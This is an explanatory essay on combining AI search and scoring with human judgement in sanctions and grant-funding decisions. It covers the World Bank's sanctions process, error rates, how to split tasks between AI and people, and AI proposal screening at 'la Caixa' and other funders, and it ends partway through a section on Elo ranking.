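# Combining AI search with human judgement in sanctions and funding decisions

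## What these institutions decide and why they turn to AI

Development banks, research councils and other public funders pay out large sums under contracts and grants. To keep that money from people who cheat, they make integrity decisions, which are decisions to fund, refuse, suspend, exclude or clear someone on evidence about fraud, corruption, misconduct or conflict of interest. Debarment, one of the heaviest of these decisions, shuts a firm or person out of an institution's contracts or funding for a fixed time or until they meet certain conditions. A sanction here means a penalty that an institution imposes on someone it deals with, not a foreign-policy measure against a state. The evidence often sits in more documents than the staff can read, which is the main argument for having AI do part of the searching and sorting. The decision belongs to a decision-maker, the named official or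 panel with the legal authority to decide and the duty to give reasons.

### A case at the World Bank

The World Bank has one of the more formal sanctions systems. In 1996 its president, James Wolfensohn, gave a speech on the "cancer of corruption", a subject that development lenders had mostly avoided until then. The World Bank's *Safeguarding Integrity in Development Finance* (2025) explains that management made the early debarment decisions, with no independent body to review them. In 2002 Dick Thornburgh, commissioned by the Bank to examine its practice, recommended independent decision-makers and a real chance for the accused to defend themselves.

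Today a case starts with a complaint to the Integrity Vice Presidency (INT), the Bank's investigating office. INT takes allegations from many sources, including an online form, and assesses all of them, according to the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). It looks for five kinds of misconduct in Bank-financed projects: corruption, fraud, collusion, coercion and obstruction. If an investigation finds enough evidence, INT either negotiates a settlement or sends a file to the suspension and debarment officer (SDO), who is the first tier of review.

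The World Bank's *Bank Procedure* (2023) lists what must be in that file. INT must name the respondent (the firm or person accused), set out the accusations and the facts, and attach its evidence. It must also include any relevant material it holds that would tend to clear the respondent (exculpatory evidence) or reduce the blame (mitigating evidence). This duty matters because the respondent has no general right to look through the Bank's documents. If INT holds an email that would clear a firm and nobody there opens it, the email will probably go unseen unless the firm has its own copy.

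If the SDO then finds the evidence sufficient, it issues a Notice of Sanctions Proceedings with a recommended sanction. Sanctions range from a letter of reprimand, through conditions that the respondent must meet to avoid debarment, to debarment itself, and the SDO can also recommend restitution. If the recommended debarment has a minimum of more than six months, the respondent loses eligibility for Bank-financed work on the day of the notice, before any appeal. INT can ask for a suspension earlier, while it is still investigating, but the SDO may grant one only if the evidence is already sufficient and would justify at least two years' debarment.

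The respondent has 90 days to contest the case, and can send the SDO a short written explanation in the meantime. If the respondent does not contest the case, the recommended sanction takes effect. A contested case goes to the Sanctions Board, which reviews the whole case afresh, holds a hearing if either side asks for one, and issues a written decision with reasons. There is no further appeal. In the ten years to fiscal 2025, the Board's cases took about ten months on average from appeal to decision, according to figures in the World Bank's *Sanctions System Data Companion* (2025).

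Most cases never reach the Board. Of the 850 respondents the Bank sanctioned in its public-sector projects between fiscal 2007 and fiscal 2025, 425 did not contest the SDO's recommendation, 263 settled, and only 162 received their sanction from the Board. For the half who did not contest, the SDO's reading of INT's file was the only review of the evidence by anyone outside INT. Evidence that INT missed or left out was unlikely to surface later.

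Four other development banks also generally enforce the Bank's debarments of more than one year, and the Bank enforces theirs. Mayer Brown's *The World Bank Group* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Bank's latest annual report on its sanctions system, says that lenders and business partners often treat a debarment as a warning sign in their own checks.

### How sure the Bank has to be

A standard of proof is the degree of certainty that a decision-maker must reach before finding against someone. The Sanctions Board asks whether it is "more likely than not" that the respondent engaged in the misconduct, meaning that the greater weight of the evidence supports that finding. INT must first prove this. If it does, the burden shifts to the respondent to show that the conduct was more likely than not no violation. The SDO applies a slightly looser test at the first tier, where the evidence must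 support a reasonable belief that misconduct is more likely than not.

This standard of proof is well below that of a criminal court. A commentator on LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, compares it with the standard in Canadian civil cases, and reports that the Board gave little weight to a not-guilty verdict in a criminal trial on the same facts. This is consistent with the lower standard, since a court can doubt a charge enough to acquit and still think it probably true. The lower standard also means that some sanctioned respondents will be innocent, and their share could be large among cases where the evidence barely meets it.

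Formal rules of evidence do not apply either. The SDO and the Board may consider any kind of evidence, including hearsay and circumstantial evidence, and decide how much weight to give each item. However, the Board may consider only the written record and the arguments at the hearing. It would presumably treat an analysis that INT produced with AI like any other document. The analysis would have to be in the record, and the Board would have to decide how much weight to give it.

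### The problem of scale

The Bank's fiscal 2025 ran from July 2024 to June 2025. Mayer Brown gives these counts for it and for the year before.

| Count for the year | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complaints received | 4,984 | 4,268 |
| Actionable complaints | 354 | 371 |
| External investigations opened | 56 | 65 |
| External investigations completed | 61 | 54 |
| Sanctions cases that INT submitted to the SDO | 13 | 19 |
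| Notices that the SDO issued | not given | 13 |

These figures are one year's counts at each stage and do not follow a single group of complaints through the system. The SDO reviewed 20 cases in fiscal 2025, one more than INT submitted, because some had arrived the year before. A complaint from the spring of 2025 may take years to produce a notice, if it ever does. Dividing 13 by 4,268 therefore does not give a success rate.

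The complaint and investigation counts come from the law firm's summary, which gives the year's settlements as 19 in one place and 20 in another. The World Bank data volume has no complaint counts to check them against. But the two sources agree where they overlap. Both report 12 respondents who did not contest the SDO's recommendation, 20 debarments that the Bank took over from other development banks, and two Sanctions Board decisions. The Board cleared three respondents in those decisions and sanctioned nobody that year.

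At 250 working days a year, 4,268 complaints come to about 17 a day, and someone has to read each one to find out whether it matters. About 9% were actionable. The few that lead to an investigation then require a second, probably larger, round of reading, because evidence of procurement fraud tends to be in bids, invoices, correspondence and company records.

The narrowing doesn't show whether INT misses real cases. Many of the nearly 3,900 complaints that did not count as actionable may have fallen outside its remit or contained nothing that anyone could pursue. The Bank could learn how many concealed a real fraud only by rereading some of them.

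AI appears to offer these institutions a way to read documents with less effort. In Devex's *How the World Bank is using AI*, Harry Daniel Lersch, one of the World Bank's AI strategists, said that the Bank had been using AI for years before systems like ChatGPT arrived. In 2026 Nation Thailand reported on Project IQ, an AI platform with which the Bank hopes to cut procurement delays and help projects deliver. However, mistakes are easier to tolerate in speeding up procurement than in helping to judge a respondent, and success in procurement is little evidence of how the same technology would do in a sanctions case.

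### How a funder decides

Research councils and other public funders mostly make decisions about grants, and the process typically begins with a call for proposals. Staff check whether the applicant's organisation is eligible, whether the application is complete and whether anyone named in it is barred from funding. Outside experts then review and score the eligible proposals, and often a panel meets to settle the ranking. An official or board makes the awards, usually working down the list until the money runs out. During the grant, the holder files progress reports and cost claims, and the funder's staff check them. If the work stalls or the claims turn out to be false, the funder can withhold payments, demand money back or terminate the grant. The details vary a good deal between funders, and some add interviews or leave out the panel.

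Funding decisions resemble sanctions decisions in several ways. Both involve more documents than the few people with the right expertise can judge. Both have serious consequences, whether for a firm's eligibility or a researcher's next five years. In both, the institution owes the person concerned some explanation, though a rejected applicant generally gets a much less detailed one than a Sanctions Board gives in its written decision.

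Sanctions bodies and funders are trying to find out different things. A sanctions case is about past conduct, such as whether a firm forged a certificate, and enough evidence could in principle settle it. Expert review is about future merit, and good judges can disagree about that without either having made a mistake. Errors in expert review are also often hard to discover later, because many rejected projects never go ahead and nobody finds out how they would have turned out. INT has to prove its case against a respondent, whereas a funding applicant has to persuade the funder, in competition with everyone else who applied.

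Funders make integrity decisions as well as judging merit. These decisions arise when staff find a copied proposal at the eligibility stage, a reviewer with a hidden tie to the applicant, or invented invoices in a cost claim. Such decisions call for the same care about evidence as a debarment case, and often fall to people whose main job is running grant competitions.

### Two kinds of AI

One kind of AI scores cases using past data. Its builders collect old cases whose outcomes they know, such as payment claims that auditors found false or valid. They describe each case by features such as the size of the claim, the age of the supplier and whether two bidders share an address. A learning algorithm then weights the features so that false claims tend to get high scores and valid ones low scores. The resulting model scores each new claim, and the system flags those that score above a threshold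 chosen by staff.

A flag marks an application, payment or person for human attention, and is not a finding. If the builders have confirmed that scores match past outcomes, a score of 0.8 means only that about 80% of past cases with similar features turned out to be false claims. The Sanctions Board's "more likely than not" standard concerns the evidence about one particular respondent, so a high score cannot meet it by itself.

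Developers train language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, to predict what comes next in very large amounts of text. The trained models can answer questions about documents, compare them, translate them and summarise them. An investigator with 50,000 files would usually pair the model with a search tool, which finds the passages that seem relevant to a question, and the model writes an answer from them. An institution does not need a stock of old cases with known outcomes to use these tools, which is an advantage if it sees only a couple of dozen cases a year.

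A scoring model reproduces any skew in its past data in every similar case. A language model can leave out the one document that mattered, or write a fluent sentence that no document supports. If an institution combines them, for example by having a language model extract facts from invoices for a scoring model to use, the language model's errors become inputs to the score.

### Counting the errors

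Suppose a funder receives 1,000 cost claims, and 20 of them contain a forged invoice. The funder is looking for forged invoices, so finding one is the positive outcome. The base rate is the share of all claims that actually contain a forged invoice, here 2%. The funder runs a scoring model, which flags 60 claims.

| | Forged invoice | No forged invoice | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 15 | 45 | 60 |
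| Not flagged | 5 | 935 | 940 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The 45 honest claims that were flagged are false positives, and the 5 forgeries that were not flagged are false negatives. Recall is the share of forgeries that the model flagged, which is 15 of 20, or 75%. Precision is the share of flags that were correct, which is 15 of 60, or 25%. Lowering the threshold would usually catch more forgeries but also flag more honest claims, so recall would rise and precision would fall.

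Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The model classifies 950 of the 1,000 claims correctly (95%), but a model that never flagged anything would classify 980 correctly and catch no forgeries.

Precision also depends heavily on the base rate. If the same model checked 1,000 claims, 100 of which contained a forgery, and caught forgeries and flagged honest claims at the same rates as before, it would flag about 75 forgeries and 41 honest claims. Its precision would rise from 25% to about 64% with no improvement in the model. If a vendor measured precision on claims where fraud was common, a funder with little fraud can therefore infer very little from that figure about how many of its own flags will be wrong.

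Recall is harder to measure than precision. Staff who follow up all 60 flags will find that 45 were wrong, but they will not learn about the 5 forgeries among the other 940 claims unless somebody reads claims the model did not flag.

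## Dividing the work between AI and people

An institution has to decide who will read the claims that a model did not flag, and what other work to leave to people. A plan such as "the AI reviews the case and a person checks it" is too coarse, because one case includes tasks as different as copying a date off an invoice and deciding whether someone lied. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) treats automation as a matter of degree, and an institution can do the same by splitting a case into steps and assigning each one separately.

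A hypothetical fund has 10,000 active grants. Serious misconduct affects about 100 of them (1%), but the fund does not know which. One grantee, a small research institute, has claimed $60,000 for laboratory equipment on three invoices from the same supplier. A former employee writes to tell the fund that the equipment never arrived and the invoices are false.

The fund can start by listing every step between that letter and a final decision, with what goes into each step, what comes out and who uses the result. "Check the invoices" is too big to be one step because it includes reading the amounts and dates, comparing them with delivery notes and bank payments, asking the supplier whether it issued the invoices, and working out whether a mismatch was fraud or bad bookkeeping. Software could do most of the reading and comparing, but not the last part. Staff should keep splitting steps until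 they can answer four questions about each one.

### Four questions for each step

One consideration in dividing the work is how easily a person can check the AI's output against a source. If the AI reports that an invoice is dated 3 March, an investigator can open it and confirm the date in under a minute, but if it reports that none of the institute's 8,000 emails mentions a delivery, the investigator has to read the emails to confirm that. The same search tool therefore produces some output that is quick to check and some that takes very long, usually the claim that there is nothing more to find.

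One consideration in dividing the work is whether the institution can undo an error. Staff can correct a draft letter until someone sends it. They can also lift a mistaken suspension, but by then the suspended institute may have laid people off. Someone also has to notice the error. The fund could reopen a wrongly closed complaint at any time, but in practice it never will if nobody reviews closed complaints.

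Steps that call for a judgement of intent, credibility or proportion need a person. In the invoice case, someone has to judge whether the institute's director knew that the invoices were false, whether the former employee is believable or has a grudge, and whether the right response is a warning, repayment or debarment. No document contains the answers. A language model will write fluent answers if asked, but the institute can't hold it accountable for a wrong one.

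When a wrong flag wastes an investigator's afternoon, the fund loses that time and can weigh the loss against the time the AI saves. But if the fund suspends an honest grantee, the error harms the grantee while the fund keeps the savings. The fund therefore has a weak incentive to look for such errors, so it should check decisions that could harm grantees more thoroughly than its own losses would justify.

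The answers don't add up to a score. If a step calls for one of these judgements, a person should make it, however well the step does on the other questions. If it doesn't, and errors are cheap to find and easy to undo, the AI can do the work while people check samples. The difficult steps are those where errors are expensive to find or fall on the grantee. There the AI can still help, but a person has to work through the evidence too. Applied to the fund, the questions give roughly this allocation:

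| Step | Cheap to check? | Can an error be undone? | Intent, credibility or proportion? | Who bears the cost? | Who does what |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intake of complaints | Yes, against the complaint | Yes, if someone notices | Some, when closing a complaint | Complainant and fund | AI logs and routes; a person decides on closure |
| Screening of grants | Flags yes, missed cases no | Wrong flags yes, missed cases rarely | Little | Honest grantees for wrong flags, fund for missed cases | AI flags; people read the flags and a discard sample |
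| Search for evidence | Each passage yes, completeness no | Yes, until the decision | Little | Grantee if a clearing document stays hidden, otherwise fund | AI searches for evidence on both sides; an investigator sets the questions and repeats part of the search |
| Verification | Quotations and sums yes, authenticity no | Yes, until the decision | Yes, for witnesses and disputed documents | Mostly grantee | Software matches quotations and totals; an investigator opens originals and contacts the supplier |
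| Drafting | Yes, sentence by sentence | Yes, until someone sends it | Yes, in the findings | Mostly grantee | AI drafts the chronology; a person writes the findings and reasons |
| Decision | No | Only partly | Yes, all of them | Grantee, its staff and the fund | The decision-maker |
| Appeal | No | Rarely | Yes, all of them | Mostly grantee | People who took no part in the first decision; AI only finds passages for them |

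A discard sample is a random sample of what the AI set aside, which people read to estimate what the AI missed. The search row includes evidence on both sides because, as with the World Bank's investigators, a document that clears someone may never reach the decision-maker if nobody opens it.

An entry such as "an investigator" achieves little until the fund names the person. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity, which requires an institution to assign it explicitly and train people for it. They warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible but lack the means to prevent harm. In the invoice case, the investigator checking the AI's search would need access to the original mailbox, enough time to use it, and the authority to delay the case.

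### What adding a person does to the results

Experimental evidence gives little support to the idea that human oversight protects against the risks of full automation. Decision-makers nevertheless often treat such oversight as a "safe harbor" from those risks, as Zanardelli (2025) observes in *The human-machine paradox*.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known synthesis, but it is now mostly of historical interest because it covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It draws 370 comparisons from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expresses each comparison as an effect size, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The combinations scored 0.64 higher than people alone, a medium to large gain, but 0.23 lower than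 whichever of the two did better alone (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The loss came from decision tasks, in which people chose among fixed options. In these tasks, the combination scored 0.27 lower than the better of the two. In creation tasks, where people produced open-ended content such as text or images, it scored 0.19 higher, but that gain is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. This is not encouraging for integrity decisions, because choosing between "suspend" and "clear" is a decision task.

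The result also depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat them by 0.46, and when the AI did, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. In one experiment that used the same design for several tasks, the AI scored 73% at spotting fake hotel reviews, people 55% and the combination 69%. In classifying birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. If so, an experienced forensic accountant might improve on an AI's reading of the institute's invoices, while a grants officer with no accounting background might make it worse.

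Most of those experiments predate current language models. A follow-up by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered only generative AI and found much the same pattern in an almost entirely new set of studies. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that had also tested the AI alone, and in these, people with AI fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20.

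These figures are somewhat uncertain. AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction for the 2026 analysis, and the three researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Small experiments tended to report larger gains over people alone, so 0.53 may be too high. Results also varied too much between experiments for either average to predict what would happen at a particular fund.

When an institution reserves a decision for a named official, the relevant comparison is with that official working without AI, and AI clearly helps on average. The shortfall against the better of the person or the AI working alone is therefore not a reason to remove people. That shortfall matters more for steps the AI could do alone, where adding a person for reassurance may take more time and reduce accuracy.

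Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, directly compared ways of dividing the work. In 2024 they paid members of the public to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. GPT-4o, then a leading model, gave a probability that each statement was true, which the researchers calibrated to match how often such statements were true. In the two selective arrangements, the AI decided a case alone when it gave its answer a probability of at least about two-thirds.

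| Who decided | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| People, without the AI's assessment | 68.9% |
| People, shown the AI's assessment | 72.3% |
| AI alone (calculated) | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its assessment | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people shown its assessment | 74.9% |

Adding people to every case lowered accuracy by a point compared with the AI alone, while adding them only to the uncertain cases raised it by more than a point. In a 2026 revision, the researchers estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, the best division would still send a substantial share of cases to people, though far fewer than before, and would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. They calculated this from the 2024 participants' behaviour rather than running a new experiment, and those participants were laypeople checking facts that have a right answer.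 The result probably applies to reading dates off invoices, but it would be a mistake to apply it to judgements of intent.

### AI recommends and a person approves

In the fund's case, the AI would read the file, recommend suspending the institute and list its reasons, and an official would approve or reject the recommendation. This arrangement is cheap and quick. People in the fact-checking experiment did better with the AI's assessment than without it, and a three-level signal, like a traffic light, helped them about as much as the exact probability.

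The weakness is in the person's contribution. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was undecided. Yet when they disagreed with a confident AI, they were too often wrong, mainly because they overrated their own information. An approving official can therefore fail by accepting a bad recommendation, the usual worry about automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), or by overruling a good one.

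Approving an AI's recommendations can also be a poor job for a person. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, under 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted a clear role and a chance to contribute. Approval suits intake, where an official can quickly see whether a complaint has gone to the right team and redirect it if not. It is a bad fit for the suspension, because checking that recommendation properly means redoing most of the case.

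### AI and person judge separately

An investigator and the AI can each assess the same evidence separately, and someone then compares the results. Disagreements point to the cases that need another look, and the investigator's view is recorded before the AI can influence it.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this with 70 doctors diagnosing written cases. The doctor and a customised GPT-4 each assessed the case, and the system then listed where they agreed and disagreed. Doctors scored 82% when they assessed the case first and 85% when the AI did, compared with 75% with conventional resources. The trial was too small to tell whether the order mattered. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of the doctors who used it.

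The separation was also weaker than planned. When doctors went first, the AI received their answers along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, its supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The AI seems to have been partly repeating the doctor's answers. The fund could avoid this by giving the AI the evidence but not the investigator's opinion.

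There is also evidence against separate judging. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, an analysis of data from 52 clinical studies, found larger gains when clinicians saw the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case before seeing the output. Separate judging also takes more work, since a person has to assess every case in full.

Agreement between an investigator and an AI can also mislead. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who treat an AI's advice as independent of what they already know, although both rest on shared evidence. Suppose the investigator and the AI each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions and both are right on 81%, so about 1.2% of the answers they agree on are wrong. If half of each one's errors are shared, both are wrong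 on 5% and both are right on 85%, so about 5.6% of the answers they agree on are wrong. A well-forged delivery note could fool both of them, and their agreement would then be almost no extra evidence that the note is genuine.

### AI supplies evidence without a recommendation

In this arrangement, the AI finds the invoices, payments and emails, shows each passage with a link to its original, and gives no opinion on whether the institute cheated. The official can check each item against its source and must make the judgement personally. The fact-checking experiment suggests that withholding the AI's opinion makes little difference to accuracy when people decide the uncertain cases. Accuracy was only 0.2 percentage points lower when they did not see it, a difference well within chance.

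Some evidence also supports giving people and AI different tasks. In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations that divided the labour did better than those that didn't, whether compared with people alone or with the better of people and AI working alone. *AutoAnalysis* describes this finding as exploratory, since those experiments may have differed in other ways. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments had assigned separate sub-tasks in advance, too few to support a conclusion.

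One objection is that choosing evidence already steers the decision. An official who receives twenty incriminating emails and no clearing ones has in effect received a recommendation, but one that is less visible than an explicit recommendation. The evidence may also be wrong. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that documentation quality improved when clinicians worked with language models, but that factual error rates remained at about 26–36%. Case files differ from medical notes, but a fund that expected far fewer errors would need its own evidence for that. And if the AI is better than the official at part of the task, such as spotting altered invoices, withholding its assessment wastes that skill.

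I expect the fund's decision step to work best if the AI provides evidence without a recommendation, because answers to the hard questions at that step can't be checked against a source.

 Separate judging is worth its cost where a second reading could catch something, for example when deciding whether a disputed invoice is authentic.

### Routine matters that a model could decide

Some decisions may not need a person at all, such as whether an application is complete, whether the sums on a claim add up, or whether a late report qualifies for a standard two-week extension. Staff who handle hundreds of these get tired, and two officers may treat the same request differently. A well-tested model with fixed settings would apply much the same test to everyone. Al-Ibrahim (2024), in *The Potential for Artificial Intelligence Assistance in Funding Research*, sees similar potential in matching proposals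 to reviewers, where staff can correct the matches before the reviews begin.

However, a consistent model can still be unfair. If it misreads invoices in one language, it will probably misread them for every grantee who uses that language, whereas the errors of several officers would be more scattered. Testing therefore has to measure the error rate for each group of grantees, not just the overall rate.

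The fund also can't simply copy the rule of automating whatever the AI is confident about. In the fact-checking experiment, about 65% of the statements were true, and accepting a false statement counted the same as rejecting a true one. Only 1% of the fund's grants involve serious misconduct, so a model with no other information could correctly give every grant a 99% chance of being clean. If the model decided every case in which it was at least two-thirds confident, it would clear all 10,000 grants, including the 100 that involve serious misconduct.

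Within the legal limits on automated decisions, a safer rule is to let the model grant routine requests and pass every proposed refusal to a person. Honest grantees then get quick answers, and no request is refused without human review. The fund would still have to check a random sample of the approvals, because a grantee who gets an extension by mistake has no reason to complain.

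## Screening funding applications

Screening new grant proposals saves experts' time only if it removes some proposals before an expert reads them in full. A funder that lets a model approve routine requests and sends every refusal to a person therefore can't apply that rule unchanged to new proposals.

Removing a good proposal does more harm than letting a weak one through. If a weak proposal gets through, reviewers will probably mark it down later, and the funder has lost a few hours of their time. If the screen removes a good proposal, it never gets a full expert review, and the funder is unlikely to discover the mistake. A positive here is a proposal worth passing on to expert review, whereas in fraud detection it is a suspected fraud. A false negative is therefore a good proposal that the screen removes, and recall is the share of good proposals that it keeps.

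Funders want to screen applications because their number is growing faster than the supply of reviewers. At UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, applications have risen by more than 80% in seven years while the number of grants has halved, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. AI-written applications may be part of the cause. Times Higher Education's *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'* quotes two research leaders, Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who say the link is not yet clear. They predict that if the trend continues, reviewers will face so many good submissions that their choices will become largely arbitrary.

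### How the "la Caixa" Foundation screens proposals

The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large charity in Barcelona, runs a yearly call for biomedical research in Spain and Portugal, with grants of up to €1 million over three years. Experts score each eligible proposal remotely from 1 to 8, and the best in each field go on to interviews. An AI screen comes just before the remote review. Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024) describe how it works in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*. They are the foundation's staff and contractors, but are fairly open about the screen's failures.

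The screen uses three small language models, specialised in biomedical text, that classify documents and don't write anything. The developers trained them on the full text of past proposals and the scores that reviewers gave them. Each model puts a new proposal in a bottom, middle or top class. In 2023, the bottom class meant a score below 5.54. The system flags a proposal for removal only if all three models put it in the bottom class. Two people who have served on the call's selection committees then look at it. If either has a reasonable doubt about removing it, the proposal goes to peer review with the rest.

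The models respond to statistical similarities between a new proposal and old ones. They have no criteria for good science, so they may flag a strong proposal because it is unusual. The foundation relies on the two human checkers to catch these mistakes.

In 2022 the foundation ran a shadow test, in which all 546 eligible proposals went to peer review as usual and the models' output had no effect. The models unanimously flagged 116 proposals and the checkers reinstated 30, so the screen would have removed 86, one of which won a grant. The checkers also read 13 proposals that no model had flagged, and both checkers rejected one that later won a grant.

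None of the 30 proposals that the human checkers reinstated reached the interviews, and the checkers confirmed the removal of the one that succeeded. This evidence is thin, but a plausible explanation is that the checkers overlook the same unusual proposals as models trained on past scores. The foundation chooses checkers who know what it normally funds, and both of the winners they rejected were very different from that.

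The models do seem to pick out weaker proposals. One of the 116 flagged proposals won funding, whereas about six to eight of 116 average proposals would have, given the call's success rate of roughly 5 to 7% in those years.

| | 2022 (shadow test) | 2023 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proposals screened | 546 | 493 | 714 |
| Flagged by all three models | 116 | 98 | 122 |
| Reinstated by people | 30 (26%) | 35 (36%) | 46 (38%) |
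| Removed | 86, on paper only | 63 | 76 |
| Reinstated proposals that won a grant | 0 | 0 | not published |
| Removed proposals that would have won | 1 | unknown | unknown |

"La Caixa" Foundation's *Results of the Call* for 2025 reports that 76 of 714 proposals were removed, each after an AI flagged it and two evaluators confirmed the flag. Of the remaining 638, 34 won grants. According to a *Nature* news report quoted in Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, the AI flagged 122 proposals and 46 were reinstated, which is consistent with the foundation's count of 76 removals.

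### What the 2025 figures leave open

These figures don't show how many of the 76 would have won. If they were as strong as the 638 that went to review, of which 5.3% won, about four would have won. If they were like the 86 in the shadow test, of which one won, the number would be about one. But a rate based on a single winner is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 6%, so the number of winners lost in 2025 could be anything from none to five.

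The 34 awards also don't show whether the screen wrongly removes winners, because the number of awards depends mainly on the budget. If a winner is removed, the money goes to the next proposal on the list and the totals look the same. The shadow test had already produced a counterexample when a member of the foundation's staff told *Nature* that the screen takes away proposals with "no chance of being finally selected".

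Screening saved a modest amount of reviewing: at three experts per proposal, removing 76 proposals avoided at least 228 of about 2,140 reviews, or 11%. To do this, the checkers made 244 quicker readings, two for each flagged proposal. After the 2022 test, many of the evaluators doubted that this was worth the effort, and some suggested a lottery among the proposals that pass the first screening. The foundation replied that a quick check takes much less effort than a full review. It rejected the lottery because about 30% of the proposals reaching review were still immature, and a draw might fund some of them.

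A wrong removal also affects the applicant beyond the current round. Under the rules in "la Caixa" Foundation's *2027 Call* (2026), researchers whose proposals fail the content screen can't lead a proposal in the next year's call. The same ban applies to those who score below 6.00 in peer review, but only after three experts have read their proposals properly.

Few funders could copy the system quickly. The models need many past proposals with a similar structure, judged by stable criteria, and a new programme has none. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues report that the foundation could not build a screen for its innovation programme because it had too little data and the proposals varied too much.

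### A keyword list against a language model

A general-purpose language model needs no training on past proposals, so it might solve this problem. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (Nagarajappa, Koley et al., 2026) tested one on 959 proposals to a national programme in India. A screening committee had passed 323 of them to peer review and rejected the other 636, and the researchers treated its decisions as correct.

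The researchers compared the language model with a much simpler word-based method. They call it TF-IDF, after a standard formula that gives a word more weight the more often it appears in a document and the fewer other documents contain it. However, they used these weights only to represent and explore the texts. They screened proposals by matching them against keyword lists that people had drawn up for this call, which favoured policy research over technology.

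The researchers gave the language model the proposals' objectives and had it classify them as fitting the call's themes or not. They then added fixed rules that excluded any proposal containing certain out-of-scope phrases.

| | Keyword list | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Committee's choices that got through | 255 | 148 |
| Committee's choices missed | 68 | 175 |
| Committee's rejects that got through | 115 | 96 |
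| Committee's rejects removed | 521 | 540 |
| Recall | 78.95% | 45.82% |
| Precision | 68.92% | 60.66% |

The language model's greater strictness explains only part of the gap. The keyword list let through 107 more of the proposals the committee chose and only 19 more of those it rejected, 126 more in total, which is a trade-off a funder would accept.

The keyword list rejected about one in five of the proposals that the committee wanted, which is far too many for a screen without human review. The funder could have used the unanimity rule from "la Caixa" and removed only the proposals that both the keyword list and the language model rejected. That would have removed 495 proposals, just over half, and missed at most 68 of the committee's choices. The number missed could be much lower, depending on how many of those 68 the language model would have kept.

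Nagarajappa and colleagues do not name the language model or print the prompt, so nobody can repeat the test or tell how far the model was behind the best ones available. The fixed exclusion rules may also have caused some of the 175 misses, since the paper doesn't separate their effect from that of the model's answers. The comparison may overstate how well the keyword list works, because people who knew the call's priorities wrote the list and the paper doesn't mention holding back a separate set of proposals to test it.

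The 45.82% figure is therefore a poor guide to how newer models would perform. A current model that read the whole proposal and was told to exclude only clear misfits would probably miss far fewer suitable proposals, though this would need testing. The researchers say they did not set out to benchmark particular models. Their main point is that a cautious filter, which excludes doubtful proposals, is the wrong tool for early screening, even with a better model. The result is also a good reason to include a keyword list in any trial, because it requires almost no resources and might perform best.

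### Agreement with experts

Most trials measure a screening tool by how often its decisions match people's. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* describes a tool that the organisation used in its yearly competitions for projects tackling social problems. The tool estimates each application's chance of passing the first round and sorts it into "Pass", "Fail" or "To Review". Staff decide the applications marked "To Review". When people audited 80 applications that the AI had passed or failed, they agreed with 70 of the decisions. In eight of the ten disagreements, the AI had been too lenient, which does less harm than being too strict.

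In the other two, the AI had failed an application that people would have passed. On a second look, the reviewers decided that the AI had been right about one and that the other would not have reached the semifinal anyway. MIT Solve doesn't report how many of the 80 were fails, which matters because many funders would tolerate two mistakes in 40 fails but not two in ten.

Stanford Impact Labs, which funds research on social problems, tried using AI to rank proposals. It receives more than 70 letters of interest a year and shortlists about 15. According to its *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding*, several AI agents first wrote background analyses of each proposal, including a literature review. Another agent then compared pairs of proposals more than a thousand times, choosing the stronger one each time.

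The lab turned these results into a ranking with the Elo system from chess. Each proposal has a rating, and the expected chance that a proposal rated A beats one rated B is 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)). A proposal rated 1,600 should beat one rated 1,400 about 76% of the time. With a common chess setting, the higher-rated proposal would gain about 8 points for winning and lose about 24 for losing, because unexpected results change the ratings more.

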